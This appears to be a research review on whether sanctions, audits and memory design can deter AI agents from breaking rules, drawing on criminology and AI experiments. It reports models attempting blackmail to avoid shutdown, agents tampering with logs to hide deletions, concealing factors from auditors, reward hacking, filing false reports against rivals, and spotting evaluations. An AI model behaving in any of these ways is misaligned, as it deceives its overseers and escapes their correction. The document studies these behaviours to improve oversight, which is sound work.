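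*How to Count AIs* argues that having goals is enough to give an agent a stake in avoiding sanctions. If a sanction on balance impedes an agent's goal, a competent agent will avoid the conduct that triggers it. However, the sanction must fall on the agent responsible, which can be hard to arrange. In the paper's hypothetical example, a household assistant creates a swarm of agents to speed up the home internet connection, and some of them get into a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives three months later, the agents that probed the routers no longer exist.

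The paper's solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. The company holds the money and computing power that the agents need, so a fine hinders them whatever their goals are. The company also outlasts the individual agents, so a fine leaves it with a smaller balance in every later episode, even if no agent remembers why.

This works only for agents whose goals extend beyond the current episode. An agent that wants to free up disk space this afternoon loses nothing if a company pays a fine next month. Kolt's article describes an intermediate case, although Kolt uses it to raise other questions. A user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. If the platform suspends the agent in the third week, the agent is less likely to reach its target. It therefore has a stake in avoiding suspension until the task ends,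 even if it has no interest in its own survival. This seems the most plausible kind of stake for current agents.

Agents might also obey the law without any threat of sanctions. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses "legal alignment", the design of AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. One of Kolt's examples is a market research agent that scrapes websites for a startup, perhaps in breach of their terms of service. A legally aligned agent would comply with those terms whether or not a website's owner was likely to sue. It would have to remember the rule, but remembering past sanctions would add little to its compliance.

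Nerantzi and Sartor recognise this possibility, and call agents whose overriding goal is to comply with norms *machinae legales*. They still think it makes sense to treat some agents as purely self-interested, like the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when it suits him. Kolt expects legal alignment to meet serious obstacles with superintelligent agents, partly because existing law was not written for them. Deterrence may therefore be needed most when a developer has tried and failed to build a law-abiding agent, which is also when the developer is least likely to know what the agent would mind losing.

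### The hazard of concerns beyond the episode

A developer could try to make sanctions more effective by training agents to care about what happens to them in later episodes. This would raise d but also give the agents new reasons to misbehave.

The agent with one remembered sanction and d = 1 refrains from deleting the files because deletion brings 10 and carries an expected penalty of 18.2. Its choice changes if it can also tamper with the logs, which takes effort equivalent to 3 and cuts its perceived risk to 1 in 20. Covert deletion then yields 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, so the agent deletes the files and hides the evidence. An agent with d = 0, facing the same delayed sanction, would also delete the files but would have no reason to touch the logs.

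Doubling the sanction to 200 would deter the covert deletion in this example. It would also double what the agent saves by tampering, from about 13 to 26, so finding a better way to hide would be worth more effort. Severe sanctions therefore work best where hiding is hard for other reasons.

Concern for later episodes can also lead an agent to protect its permissions, alter the record of its violations, or resist being shut down. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments in which AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. Its proposal would let agents run companies with property to defend, and it discusses the objection that an AI might make a "treacherous turn", behaving well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The deterrence condition allows for this, because good conduct that rests on p and s ends once the agent becomes too well hidden to catch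 or too powerful to sanction.

An operator can avoid the problem by imposing the sanction before the episode ends. If the job runs over many episodes, an agent with a stake only in that job has less to protect than one with an open-ended interest in its own future.

### The case against threats

Even if threats worked, there would be reasons not to make them. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Carlsmith defines threats as actions people take only or mainly because an AI does not want them to, in the hope of influencing its incentives. Negative reward and weight updates are not necessarily threats in this sense, and neither is revoking a permission in order to protect the files. But a user who also took away unrelated tools for a month, purely because the agent would dislike it, would be carrying out a threat.

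Carlsmith objects on moral grounds that people are creating beings that may have interests that count morally, and are already planning to control their motives and options. He finds it especially disturbing to threaten these beings as well, above all if they have no fair way to opt out. He thinks punishment of AIs should at least meet the standards people apply to one another, which require it to be limited, humane, proportionate and responsive to the offender's circumstances and state of mind. He suspects that even existing human practice is not good enough.

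He disagrees with Nerantzi and Sartor, who set aside the moral objection to deterrence on the grounds that AI agents have no moral rights. He expects AI systems to have some kind of moral standing. If he is right, their reply to the objection fails, although the economics would be unaffected.

Carlsmith's prudential objection concerns how threats affect relations between powerful agents. Someone who makes a threat commits to making things worse for someone else, even if carrying it out would by then serve no other purpose. He regards conflicts of this kind as basically the worst way the future could go wrong, and he does not want people to be the first to bring threats into their dealings with AIs. He admits that the game theory is complicated.

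These objections are much weaker against a week without tools than against threats of serious harm. But weak enforcement pushes operators towards harsher sanctions. If an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, has d = 0.7 and would face the sanction two episodes later, the sanction must exceed about 2,040 to outweigh a gain of 10. At a 50% chance, 41 is enough. An operator who takes Carlsmith's worries seriously but still wants deterrence should therefore improve monitoring before making sanctions harsher.

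Deterrence also faces a strategic problem. If people threaten an AI only because it responds to threats, the AI has a reason to stop responding. If it adopted a policy of ignoring such threats, people would have to either carry out a pointless punishment or show that they had been bluffing.

### When forgetting improves behaviour

An agent sometimes behaves better because it cannot remember. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an operator who wants to use an AI for one real task but does not know whether the AI is aligned (shares the operator's aims). In the task, the AI can take a good action or a bad one, and the operator cannot restrict its options or punish it. But the operator can first run N tests that look exactly like the real task, and can wipe the AI's memory after each one. The AI understands this arrangement but never knows whether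 its current task is real.

A misaligned AI gets R if it takes the bad action in the real task, −1 if it takes the good action there, and 0 if the operator never deploys it. Its actions in tests affect it only through the decision to deploy. Suppose the operator deploys it only after N good results. An AI that could remember would behave well N times, recognise that the tests were over, and take the bad action. An AI that forgets cannot tell these situations apart, so it has to take the good action with the same probability q in all of them. Its expected payoff is

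qᴺ × [(1 − q)R − q]

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it can expect once deployed. If it always takes the bad action, it never gets deployed. If it always takes the good one, it gets deployed and ends up with −1. It does best in between, at

q = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R = 4 and nine tests, q is 0.72. The misaligned AI passes all nine tests about 5% of the time, and if it passes, it takes the bad action in the real task 28% of the time. The chance that it gets deployed and does harm is therefore about 1.5%, whereas with full memory and the same nine tests, harm would be certain.

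Chen and colleagues call the first result screening and the second disciplining. Screening becomes almost perfect as the number of tests grows, because a misaligned AI never chooses a q above R/(R + 1) and so will almost surely fail at least one test.

An operator who can commit to a policy in advance may prefer to rely on discipline. With R = 4 and a large number of tests, a pass mark just below 80% would lead the misaligned AI to behave well almost 80% of the time, both in tests and in the real task. The operator would then deploy it nearly every time, and would gain on average if the benefit from the good action is more than a quarter of the harm from the bad one. This fails without a binding commitment, because if the misaligned AI were worth deploying, the operator would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and the AI would have no reason to behave well.

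Although Chen and colleagues describe their operator as unable to punish, the AI holds back because a bad action might prevent its deployment. This is close to deterrence in the sense used here. The AI expects this consequence because it knows how the tests work, so even an AI with no record of any sanction can expect it.

Memory would undermine the mechanism by helping the AI distinguish tests from real use. An AI that can recognise tests faces a high risk during them and none in real use, instead of the same moderate risk everywhere. Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work when the AI has some clues about whether it is being tested, given enough tests and provided that every clue it might see in real use also has some chance of appearing in a test. A memory store would break that condition if it contained something no test could reproduce, such as months of correspondence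 with real customers.

An operator facing an AI with perfect memory could randomize the number of tests. This too works if the operator can commit to the plan. Otherwise the plan fails, as can be shown by reasoning backward from the last point where deployment could happen. At that point, the AI knows that the task is real and takes the bad action if it is misaligned. The operator can foresee this, so it will deploy only if it already thought the AI was probably aligned, and it will have learned nothing useful from the tests.

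Chen and colleagues make the strong assumption that the operator can build convincing simulations and grade every result correctly, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a long business project. They leave out retraining, and note that a misaligned AI might be less disciplined if it expected a successor with similar aims to replace it after a failed test. They also make the worst-case assumption that the misaligned AI would rather never be deployed than behave well in deployment. If it preferred behaving well in deployment to not being deployed, the operator could get perfect behaviour from it, with or without memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that running an AI repeatedly with altered memories might be unethical.

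An operator can give an AI partial memory. Chen and colleagues suggest that if the aim is discipline, telling the AI that it has already taken a bad action could give it more reason to take the good one next time. They also point out that an operator could let an AI build up a history, pause it, and run many copies from that point. Every copy would remember the same past without knowing whether its present task was real. In principle, the coding agent could keep its note about the revoked permission and still be unable to tell whether the full disk was a test.

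## Evidence from people: how being caught changes perceived risk

The deterrence calculation assumed that an agent raises its estimate of the risk after a sanction and lowers it after an unpunished violation. Criminologists have measured whether people do the same. People differ from language models in many ways, but they have memories and something to lose, so they show how much a remembered sanction can deter an agent that has both.

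Researchers used to treat specific and general deterrence as separate processes. Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, argued that a single theory could cover both. In their account, people learn about risk from their own and other people's experiences of being punished and of escaping punishment. A shoplifter with one arrest has probably also got away with it several times, and may have friends who shoplift too, so it makes little sense to ask whether specific or general deterrence applies to that person. Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence*, an essay in the American Society of Criminology's newsletter, still hold that the distinction has no clear meaning, because everyone has both kinds of experience.

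Getting away with an offence matters as much to perceived risk as being punished for one. A study that recorded only arrests would miss much of what offenders know about the risk, because most of their offences never lead to an arrest.

### What one arrest does

Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, estimated how much an arrest changes a person's perceived risk. They used data from Pathways to Desistance, which followed 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. Most had committed felonies, 84% were male, and their average age when they joined was 16. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015), a US Justice Department bulletin, explains that researchers interviewed participants every six months for three years and then once a year. The interviews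 covered crimes the police had never detected, and the researchers checked arrest records separately. About 90% of the sample took part in each round.

Because the interviews were repeated, Anwar and Loughran could relate changes in a person's beliefs to what had happened since the last interview, measured as the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes the person admitted to. They found that someone who commits one crime and is arrested then perceives a risk 6.3 percent higher than if they had not been arrested.

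Their abstract does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. For someone who would otherwise have put the risk at 50%, the first gives about 53% and the second about 56%. Percentage points seem more likely, because if people average their old estimate with their latest arrest rate, giving each a fixed weight, an arrest for a single crime makes the same difference in percentage points whatever their old estimate was. The later bulletin, with Loughran as lead author, puts the average rise at about 5 percent, again without specifying the unit or explaining the lower figure. The effect is modest on any of these readings.

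An arrest raises the perceived risk of being caught less for people who commit many crimes between interviews. The bulletin describes the 5 percent increase as "divided by each crime committed", which seems to mean that one arrest in ten crimes would raise a person's estimate of the risk by only half a percent. Crimes that the police do not detect lower the estimate.

Anwar and Loughran also found that experienced offenders respond less to an arrest than beginners do. A person with a long record already has a good idea of how often the police catch them, so they learn little from one more arrest. Arrests early in a criminal career may therefore deter more than later ones.

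An arrest for an aggressive crime, such as assault, also raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, though perhaps slightly less. Anwar and Loughran conclude that the updating is partly specific to the type of crime. The bulletin instead describes an arrest as affecting only the perceived risk of the same type of crime, as does a summary in *On Deterrence* by Schubert and Mulvey, two of the Pathways investigators. The original study's abstract does not support such a sharp division. Even partial specificity could matter, because an offender who expects to be caught for one type of crime might switch to another.

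### Whose experience counts

Thomas, Loughran and Piquero (2013), in *Do individual characteristics explain variation in sanction risk updating*, studied serious young offenders and found that those with low verbal IQ or early behavioural problems gave more weight to new information and raised their perceived risk more after an arrest. These offenders may be easier to deter than criminologists had assumed. But if they give more weight to new information, they should also become bolder after getting away with a crime.

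In *Direct and Indirect Experiential Effects in an Updating Model of Deterrence*, Wilson, Loughran and Paternoster (2017) again used the Pathways data and added relatives' experiences to the model. Perceived risk fell most when family members had committed crimes and escaped arrest. It also seemed to fall when family members had committed crimes, whether or not the police had arrested them. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which people only count arrests and escapes, since a relative's arrest should then raise perceived risk. Perhaps living with people who break the law makes the risk seem tolerable or remote, whatever happens to them. Participants with poor impulse control relied more on their own experience than on their relatives'.

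These results all come from one sample, and Loughran worked on all of them, so they don't independently confirm each other. In *Deterring Delinquents*, Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga used a different sample, the Denver Youth Survey, which followed young people at high risk of offending. They too found that perceived risk depended on earlier perceived risk, personal experience of crime and arrest, and what people observed among their peers.

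Matsueda and colleagues also describe how people might fail to update their estimates of risk carefully. A dramatic event such as an arrest can outweigh less vivid information, and some people stick to their first estimate whatever happens. Someone who has avoided arrest many times may feel "due" for one. Earlier research suggested that people who have never offended tend to overestimate the risk. As in the calculation for AI agents, they don't discover the error while they keep obeying the law.

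### How quickly the effect fades

If people update their beliefs and then remember, an arrest should have much the same effect on those beliefs whether it happened last week or five months ago. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (*Criminology*, August 2026) tested this with the Pathways data and the Denver survey. Among people arrested shortly before their interview, the update in perceived risk was relatively large and statistically significant. Among people arrested earlier in the period the interview covered, it was small and not statistically significant. The estimated effect was largest immediately after the arrest and declined with time.

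If the effect fades between interviews, the 5 and 6.3 percent figures, which average over all arrests, probably understate the immediate effect and overstate what remains months later. The study's explanation is that people drift back towards their earlier beliefs, as psychologists have observed with other kinds of new information. This need not involve forgetting, since a person can remember an arrest perfectly well and gradually stop treating it as a guide to what will happen next. Someone arrested in January has also had months by June to commit crimes without getting caught. That is a sound reason to lower their estimate of the risk, and it could explain some of the fading unless the analysis fully accounts for it.

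A sanction may therefore need repeating to keep deterring people who remember the last one. But repetition also gives offenders more experience, and experienced offenders respond less to each new arrest.

### From belief to behaviour

Loughran and colleagues point out that an arrest deters someone only if it raises their perceived risk and this makes them less likely to offend. The evidence so far concerns beliefs, and evidence on behaviour is harder to interpret.

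Pathways participants who thought arrest was more likely generally reported fewer crimes, but this pattern did not hold among those who put the risk below 30%. Offending fell steadily as estimates rose from 30% to 90%, and more steeply above that. If 6.3 percent means percentage points, someone who started at 10% would need four arrests in a row, each for a single crime, to pass 30%, even if their estimate did not fall between arrests. In the deterrence condition, by contrast, a severe enough sanction can make up for a low risk. The bulletin suggests that offenders do not find a threat credible when they put the risk below 30%. Another possible explanation is that this group includes many habitual offenders who would be hard to deter at any level of risk.

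The association could also run the other way. People who commit many crimes and get away with them learn that the risk is low, so low perceived risk may be partly a result of offending. Studies that follow people over time help because they measure beliefs first and behaviour afterwards. According to Matsueda and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind found weak or no deterrent effects, while studies that asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation found significant ones. In their own data, perceived risk predicted theft and violence, but so did the excitement and status that young people expected from crime.

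Nobody assigned arrests at random in the Pathways study or the Denver survey, so something other than arrest may explain the changes in perceived risk. A police crackdown, for instance, could lead to more arrests and also convince people who escaped arrest that the risk had risen. Age could also play a part. *Cognitive loopholes of crime* (Decrop, McManamon and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,170 male Pathways participants and found that their expectations of punishment rose during adolescence. Researchers who don't account for this trend could mistake an effect of age for an effect of arrest.

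Pathways participants whom the courts sent to an institution were rearrested at nearly the same rate as those on probation, once the researchers matched people with similar backgrounds. Before matching, the institution group averaged 1.2 new arrests a year and the probation group 0.63, mostly because courts send the riskiest offenders to institutions. Longer stays did not noticeably reduce offending either. The bulletin concludes that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, which fits the earlier argument for improving monitoring before making an agent's sanctions harsher.

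Whether arrest deters someone may also depend on what they have to lose. The bulletin cites research on domestic violence in Milwaukee in which arrest reduced later violence among men who were married and employed, but increased it among men who were neither. This was apparently because the two groups had different stakes in obeying the law.

Studies of updating give fairly good evidence that arrests and escapes are associated with changes in perceived risk, but they do not establish that those changes reduced crime. Mears and Stafford argue more broadly that criminologists know little about how much, or under what conditions, legal sanctions deter crime. One reason they give is that every punishment has some level of certainty, severity and speed. A study that varies only severity measures its effect at particular levels of certainty and speed, and the result may not hold at other levels.

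### Offending more carefully

A person who takes the risk seriously can also respond by offending less often or more covertly. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, a term the sociologist Jack Gibbs introduced in 1975. A street dealer who hides his drugs nearby instead of carrying them is responding to the threat of arrest, but he is still dealing. Car thieves choose their targets carefully and try to look like ordinary drivers.

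*Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a systematic review, found that perceived risk can lead offenders to develop new methods. Dealers on streets with security cameras, for example, learned to move without showing their faces. The review connects this to work by the criminologists Bruce Jacobs and Michael Cherbonneau, among others, on offenders who treat a high risk of getting caught as a reason to plan better. Offenders develop these skills slowly by reflecting on their own experience, and much faster by learning from others.

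Restrictive deterrence makes falling arrest numbers hard to interpret, because they could mean less crime or better concealment. It may also weaken deterrence over time, since each crime an offender hides lowers their perceived risk and may encourage more offending. A sanction can therefore change someone's behaviour as the theory predicts without making the public safer. An AI agent that learned to hide its deletions would pose the same problem.

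### What carries over to agents with records

Stafford and Warr's scheme fits an agent with a memory store quite well. The store can record when the agent and other agents were sanctioned and when they escaped sanction. An agent with a long record can also respond less to a new sanction, as experienced offenders do, because one more entry changes an estimate based on hundreds of entries less than one based on three. A sanction should therefore have more effect if the operator imposes it early, before the store fills with unpunished violations.

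Wilson and colleagues' results suggest a risk in sharing such records. Designers might add other agents' sanctions to a common store as warnings, but an agent that reads them also learns that agents like it break the rule. In the Pathways families, even offending that led to arrest seemed to lower perceived risk. Language models may not react as teenagers do, but a designer could test this by comparing how agents respond to an entry that describes another agent's violation and to one that states only the rule and the penalty.

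The natural fading seen in people does not carry over to an agent's stored notes. A note that the user revoked delete permission reads the same after a year as it did after a day. Its influence can still decline if newer entries crowd it out, if the system stops retrieving it, or if the agent records many later violations that nobody punished. If a program deletes the note, its effect ends at once. An operator who wants an old sanction to count for less has to arrange that, for example by dating each entry and giving it an expiry date. A drawback of permanent records is that mistaken sanctions don't fade on their own either.

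People also react to how a sanction feels, whereas a record contains only what someone wrote down. *Does the Severity of Sanctions Influence Learning about Enforcement Policy* describes a laboratory game in which players could take from others and had to learn from experience whether their chance of detection was high or low. The severity of the penalty influenced how they learned about the chance of detection, although the two are logically separate. Severity might also affect a language model's estimate of that chance if the model read a vivid account of a penalty, but it would not affect the estimate of an agent that relied only on running totals of violations and sanctions.

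The effect of uncertainty on people may also not transfer to AI agents. Among Pathways participants who thought the risk of being caught was low, higher perceived risk was more strongly associated with less offending for money when they were also unsure what the risk was. The bulletin suggests that police could use this by patrolling unpredictably. An agent that only weighs expected gains against expected losses would respond only to its average estimate of the risk. Unpredictable checks would therefore deter it no better than regular ones with the same overall detection rate, unless it could predict the regular ones. Language models might share the human dislike of unknown risks because they learn from human writing, but that needs testing.

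An agent whose weights stay fixed has no obvious counterpart to growing up. The closest is an upgrade, in which a new model takes over the old one's records and may immediately treat them as more or less important than the old model did. Agents are easier to study than people in one important respect, because an experimenter can run the same model on the same task with and without the record of a sanction.

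## Experiments with threats and penalties inside a single run

A stored record of a sanction can deter an agent only if the agent would respond to the same information in its instructions. The simplest experiments therefore do not test memory. The experimenter puts a threat or a penalty into the agent's context and observes what the agent does before the episode ends.

### Stating the chance of an audit

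In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described simulations in which a model working for a company learns that it will be shut down and can try to prevent this by blackmailing the person responsible. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether the prospect of an audit would change this behavior. The system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) gave the probability of an audit as 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%.

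The rate of harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 as the stated probability rose. The models also discussed the probability more in their written reasoning. Neither remembered avoidance nor the mere mention of auditing can explain this if the prompts differed only in the number.

If Opus 4 and R1 started near the blackmail rates that Anthropic measured, a cut of 49 percentage points would still leave Opus 4 blackmailing in about 47% of runs and R1 in about 30%.

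It is also unclear what the models expected to lose, because a probability of audit does not specify a penalty. A model could infer that a penalty would follow detection. It could also infer that an auditor would expose the blackmail and stop it from working, which would reduce the gain from blackmail without threatening any loss. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the model that any audit will take place after the shutdown decision is final, when it would be too late to stop the blackmail from working.

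The study also tested warnings that the engineering team would lose their jobs or that the company would deactivate other instances of the agent. Neither warning had a consistent effect, although the models generally acknowledged the consequences in their reasoning. The study attributes this to self-preservation outweighing the named harm. But both harms fall on someone other than the agent making the choice, so they could deter only an agent whose goals give weight to the engineers or to its copies. The result is weak evidence about whether an agent would be deterred by sanctions that hinder its own task, such as lost permissions.

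In another condition, the prompt described the scenario as a behavioural evaluation. Opus 4's blackmail rate hardly changed, R1's fell somewhat, and Sonnet 4's fell to the level it reached under a high audit probability. Mentioning an audit might therefore make Sonnet 4 blackmail less partly because it suggests that the situation is a test. That explanation fits Opus 4 poorly, because Opus 4 responded to the audit probability but hardly to being told that the scenario was an evaluation.

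### Newer models and weaker threats

All three models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may blackmail so rarely in this scenario that there is nothing to deter. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models on blackmail under up to five sets of instructions. One set told the model that a compliance team would review its actions, and another that no human would see them. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed in at most 1% of runs under every set, but DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed more often.

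If a model refrains from blackmail even when told that nobody is watching, stated monitoring is not what deters it. The model may have learned not to blackmail, or it may recognise a well-known test. Anthropic found signs in some runs of its 2026 simulated deployments that models recognised an evaluation, and warned that subtler recognition is hard to rule out. Either way, to measure deterrence, researchers need a violation that current models still commit.

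*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) is a criminological study of reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is marked. It compared the reasons models gave for refusing to cheat with what agents did when they had the chance. DeepSeek and Qwen had cited deterrence most often in their refusals, yet the study's deterrent cue had no effect on their cheating. The study suggests that oversight may need to be part of an agent's environment, because stating it in the instructions may not be enough.

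This result shows that a model's talk of deterrence is poor evidence that a threat will affect its behaviour. It does not contradict the blackmail study, which involved different models, a different offence and a different threat.

Pressure can also make conduct worse. In an exploratory part of the same study, repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated. The criticism accompanied failure at the task and was not a penalty for breaking a rule, but an operator's reprimand can easily address both. A coding agent that is told "you deleted the originals" and "the disk is still full" has reason to follow the rule, but also to finish the task by any available means.

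### Incentives that models must work out for themselves

An agent that is told a probability still has to work out what it implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference it makes to do that calculation for the agent.

Their models had to answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. In a question about hiring, for example, the parts include the candidates' identity, their punctuality and their experience. A verifier can check a rating by changing one part several times and counting how often the answer changes. If the answer would change in a proportion Δ of cases, the honest rating is Δ. For each part that the verifier checks with n trial changes, a model that gives the rating r has an expected loss of

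(r − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second comes from noise in a small number of trials and applies even to an honest model. With Δ = 0.5 and three trials, the total penalty is 0.083 for an honest rating and 0.333 for a rating of 0, so honesty is penalized less whenever the verifier checks regardless of the ratings.

But checks cost money, so a verifier may prefer to check the parts that the model rates as important. The model can then avoid a penalty by rating a part 0, because that part goes unchecked. The user of the coding agent would create the same incentive by inspecting only the deletions that the agent reports.

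Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a program that perfectly maximised its score would do. It hid 36.9% of the factors when checks followed the ratings, and none when checks ignored the ratings. Reserving a tenth of the checks to be made regardless of the ratings brought honest reporting back to about 98%, without adding more checks. Rewarding the program for each factor it reported led it to claim that irrelevant factors had mattered.

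Five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families then faced the same choice, on questions from four benchmarks. Each model read a description of the audit rule and picked from a list of ready-made reports, some honest and some distorted. In one version, each report came with its expected reward, and the models almost always hid factors when checks followed the ratings and reported honestly when checks did not. In the other version, the models had to work out the best choice from the description, and under the rule that rewarded honesty they chose it much less often than in the first version.

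The near-perfect switching shows little more than that the models can read a table and follow an instruction, because the prompt contained instructions to maximise their reward and, in the version with numbers, to pick the highest one. The weaker result comes from conditions closer to those of a working agent, which might know that its user sometimes checks the logs but would rarely see the expected loss from each action. If this result holds for other kinds of violation, a memory store that lists the current risk and the likely sanction should deter better than a record of old episodes from which the agent has to calculate them.

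Zhang and colleagues also ran repeated games in which the prompt showed the model its running score and the results of recent rounds. The models hid more when checks followed the ratings. The pattern was clearer for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in games of 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this within-episode adaptation only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

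Stating the penalty for a violation can make the violation seem permitted to anyone willing to accept the penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents apparently saw the fine as the price of permission to be late. A table of rewards similarly turns honesty into one option among several, each with a stated reward, and Zhang's models abandoned honesty when concealment earned a higher reward.

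The deterrence condition implies that a stated 2% chance of losing 50 should deter an agent as well as a 20% chance of losing 5. Penalties applied during training can work differently. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) varied the frequency of audits while training a model with reinforcement learning. The rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers in comparisons rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability. With a 2% audit probability and a penalty factor of 50, the rate was 0.672, barely above the 0.666 without audits. The study attributes part of the difference to variance in the training signal, which does not affect an agent reading a stated threat.

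### Punishment in a public-goods game

In the experiments so far, the threat came from an operator. Agents can also sanction one another, and economists use a standard game to study this in people. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In the version with punishment, players see what the others contributed and can pay 1 token to take 3 away from someone else. Earlier studies found that this option raised people's final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

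In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Contributions fell slightly at every size when punishment was available. The last column shows how the punishment a player received varied with its contribution. A positive number means the agents punished generous players more.

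| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

At three model sizes, the agents mostly punished the players who contributed most. An agent that learned from those punishments would contribute less, but this doesn't explain why contributions fell furthest with the 3B model, whose punishments had almost no relation to what players contributed.

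People who are punished for contributing little sometimes take revenge on the players they blame. Teo looked for this by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was close to zero at every size, between −0.13 and 0.12. This is limited evidence that agents don't retaliate, because they may not have known that anyone had punished them. The printed prompt for punishing lists only the current round's contributions.

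The main result has a similar problem, because the prompts that asked for a contribution do not mention punishment in the versions Teo prints. They show past contributions and earnings, so an agent could at most have noticed that it earned less than expected. A player who doesn't know that low contributions lead to punishment cannot be deterred by it. The experiment shows that adding a punishment stage did not produce cooperation, but not that the agents understood a threat and ignored it.

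The fall in contributions may not be reliable either. Teo relabelled the sanction as a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment" while keeping the payoffs the same. The 14B model contributed 5.92 tokens in the final round under "points" and 10.70 under "punishment". The 7B model contributed 16.03 under "fee", more than it did without a punishment stage. The differences between labels were therefore sometimes larger than the effect of punishment. Teo's study is a single-author working draft on an old model family. Its parser also counted unreadable punishment decisions as zero, which understates how much the agents punished.

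High contributions under an institution that allows punishment, however, need not be the result of punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose to play under an institution that allowed both rewards and punishments. Llama-3.3-70B nearly always chose it and contributed 18.71 tokens on average, against 18.3 for people in an earlier study. But people punished more often than they rewarded, at a ratio of 1.66, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, with ratios from 0 to 0.88.

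A model can also simulate people who are deterred by punishment without being deterred itself. *Law in Silico* (2025) asked Qwen2.5-72B to simulate people in several countries and found that simulated crime fell as the stated punishment became more severe. The model had nothing to gain from the crimes or lose from the punishments. The result is evidence that it has learned how people are supposed to respond to the law, but an agent could use that knowledge without responding the same way.

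### Removal, and agents that misuse it

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied a harsher sanction: removing an agent for the rest of the simulation, so that it earns nothing more. They built three environments, in which marketing agents compete for the votes of simulated users, chatbots compete to give the preferred answer to a request, and fishing agents share a lake whose stock can collapse. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and each agent's context kept its five most recent rounds. The agents received norms adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report one another for breaking them.

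Half the agents in each run were meant to behave badly. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of them by fine-tuning Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They prompted others to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or direct instructions to abuse the reporting system.

In the simplest mechanism, any report immediately removes its target. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good agents and also filed false reports against competitors. One marketing agent, which had not been fine-tuned to file false reports, explained that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the marketing and chatbot environments, the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

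The fishing agents with the same fine-tuning mostly reported accurately. A fishing agent benefits when a rival that is overfishing is removed, while a marketing agent benefits from losing any rival. Bad agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt were less selective, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishing agents within three rounds. Some reports counted as false were probably true, since the model that labelled violations caught only 76% to 80% of those found by a stronger judge. That error is unlikely to explain the large gap between good and bad agents.

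Agents can use false reports to get rivals sanctioned. A few of the fine-tuned agents threatened to report their rivals to gain leverage over them, so an enforcement system can give agents a way to threaten each other.

It helped to have a small language model check each report before any agent was removed, but a false reporter could try again in the next round without penalty. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This worked very well against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. Among the fine-tuned chatbots, it separated good agents from bad ones worse than chance, scoring 0.72 on a scale where chance is 1.

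Their most dependable mechanism keeps a reliability score for each agent. If checks have confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. One rejected report lowers the score to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs 6 confirmed reports after one rejection, 18 after two and 36 after three. If every rejection carried the same penalty, an agent could keep filing false reports indefinitely by mixing in enough true ones. Reports from agents with low scores count for less when the system decides whether to investigate.

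In 11 of 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, this mechanism ranked first or second among the five compared. Among the fine-tuned chatbots, it scored 2.39, against 1.10 for immediate removal. It also often used less checking, because unreliable agents could no longer trigger an investigation as easily.

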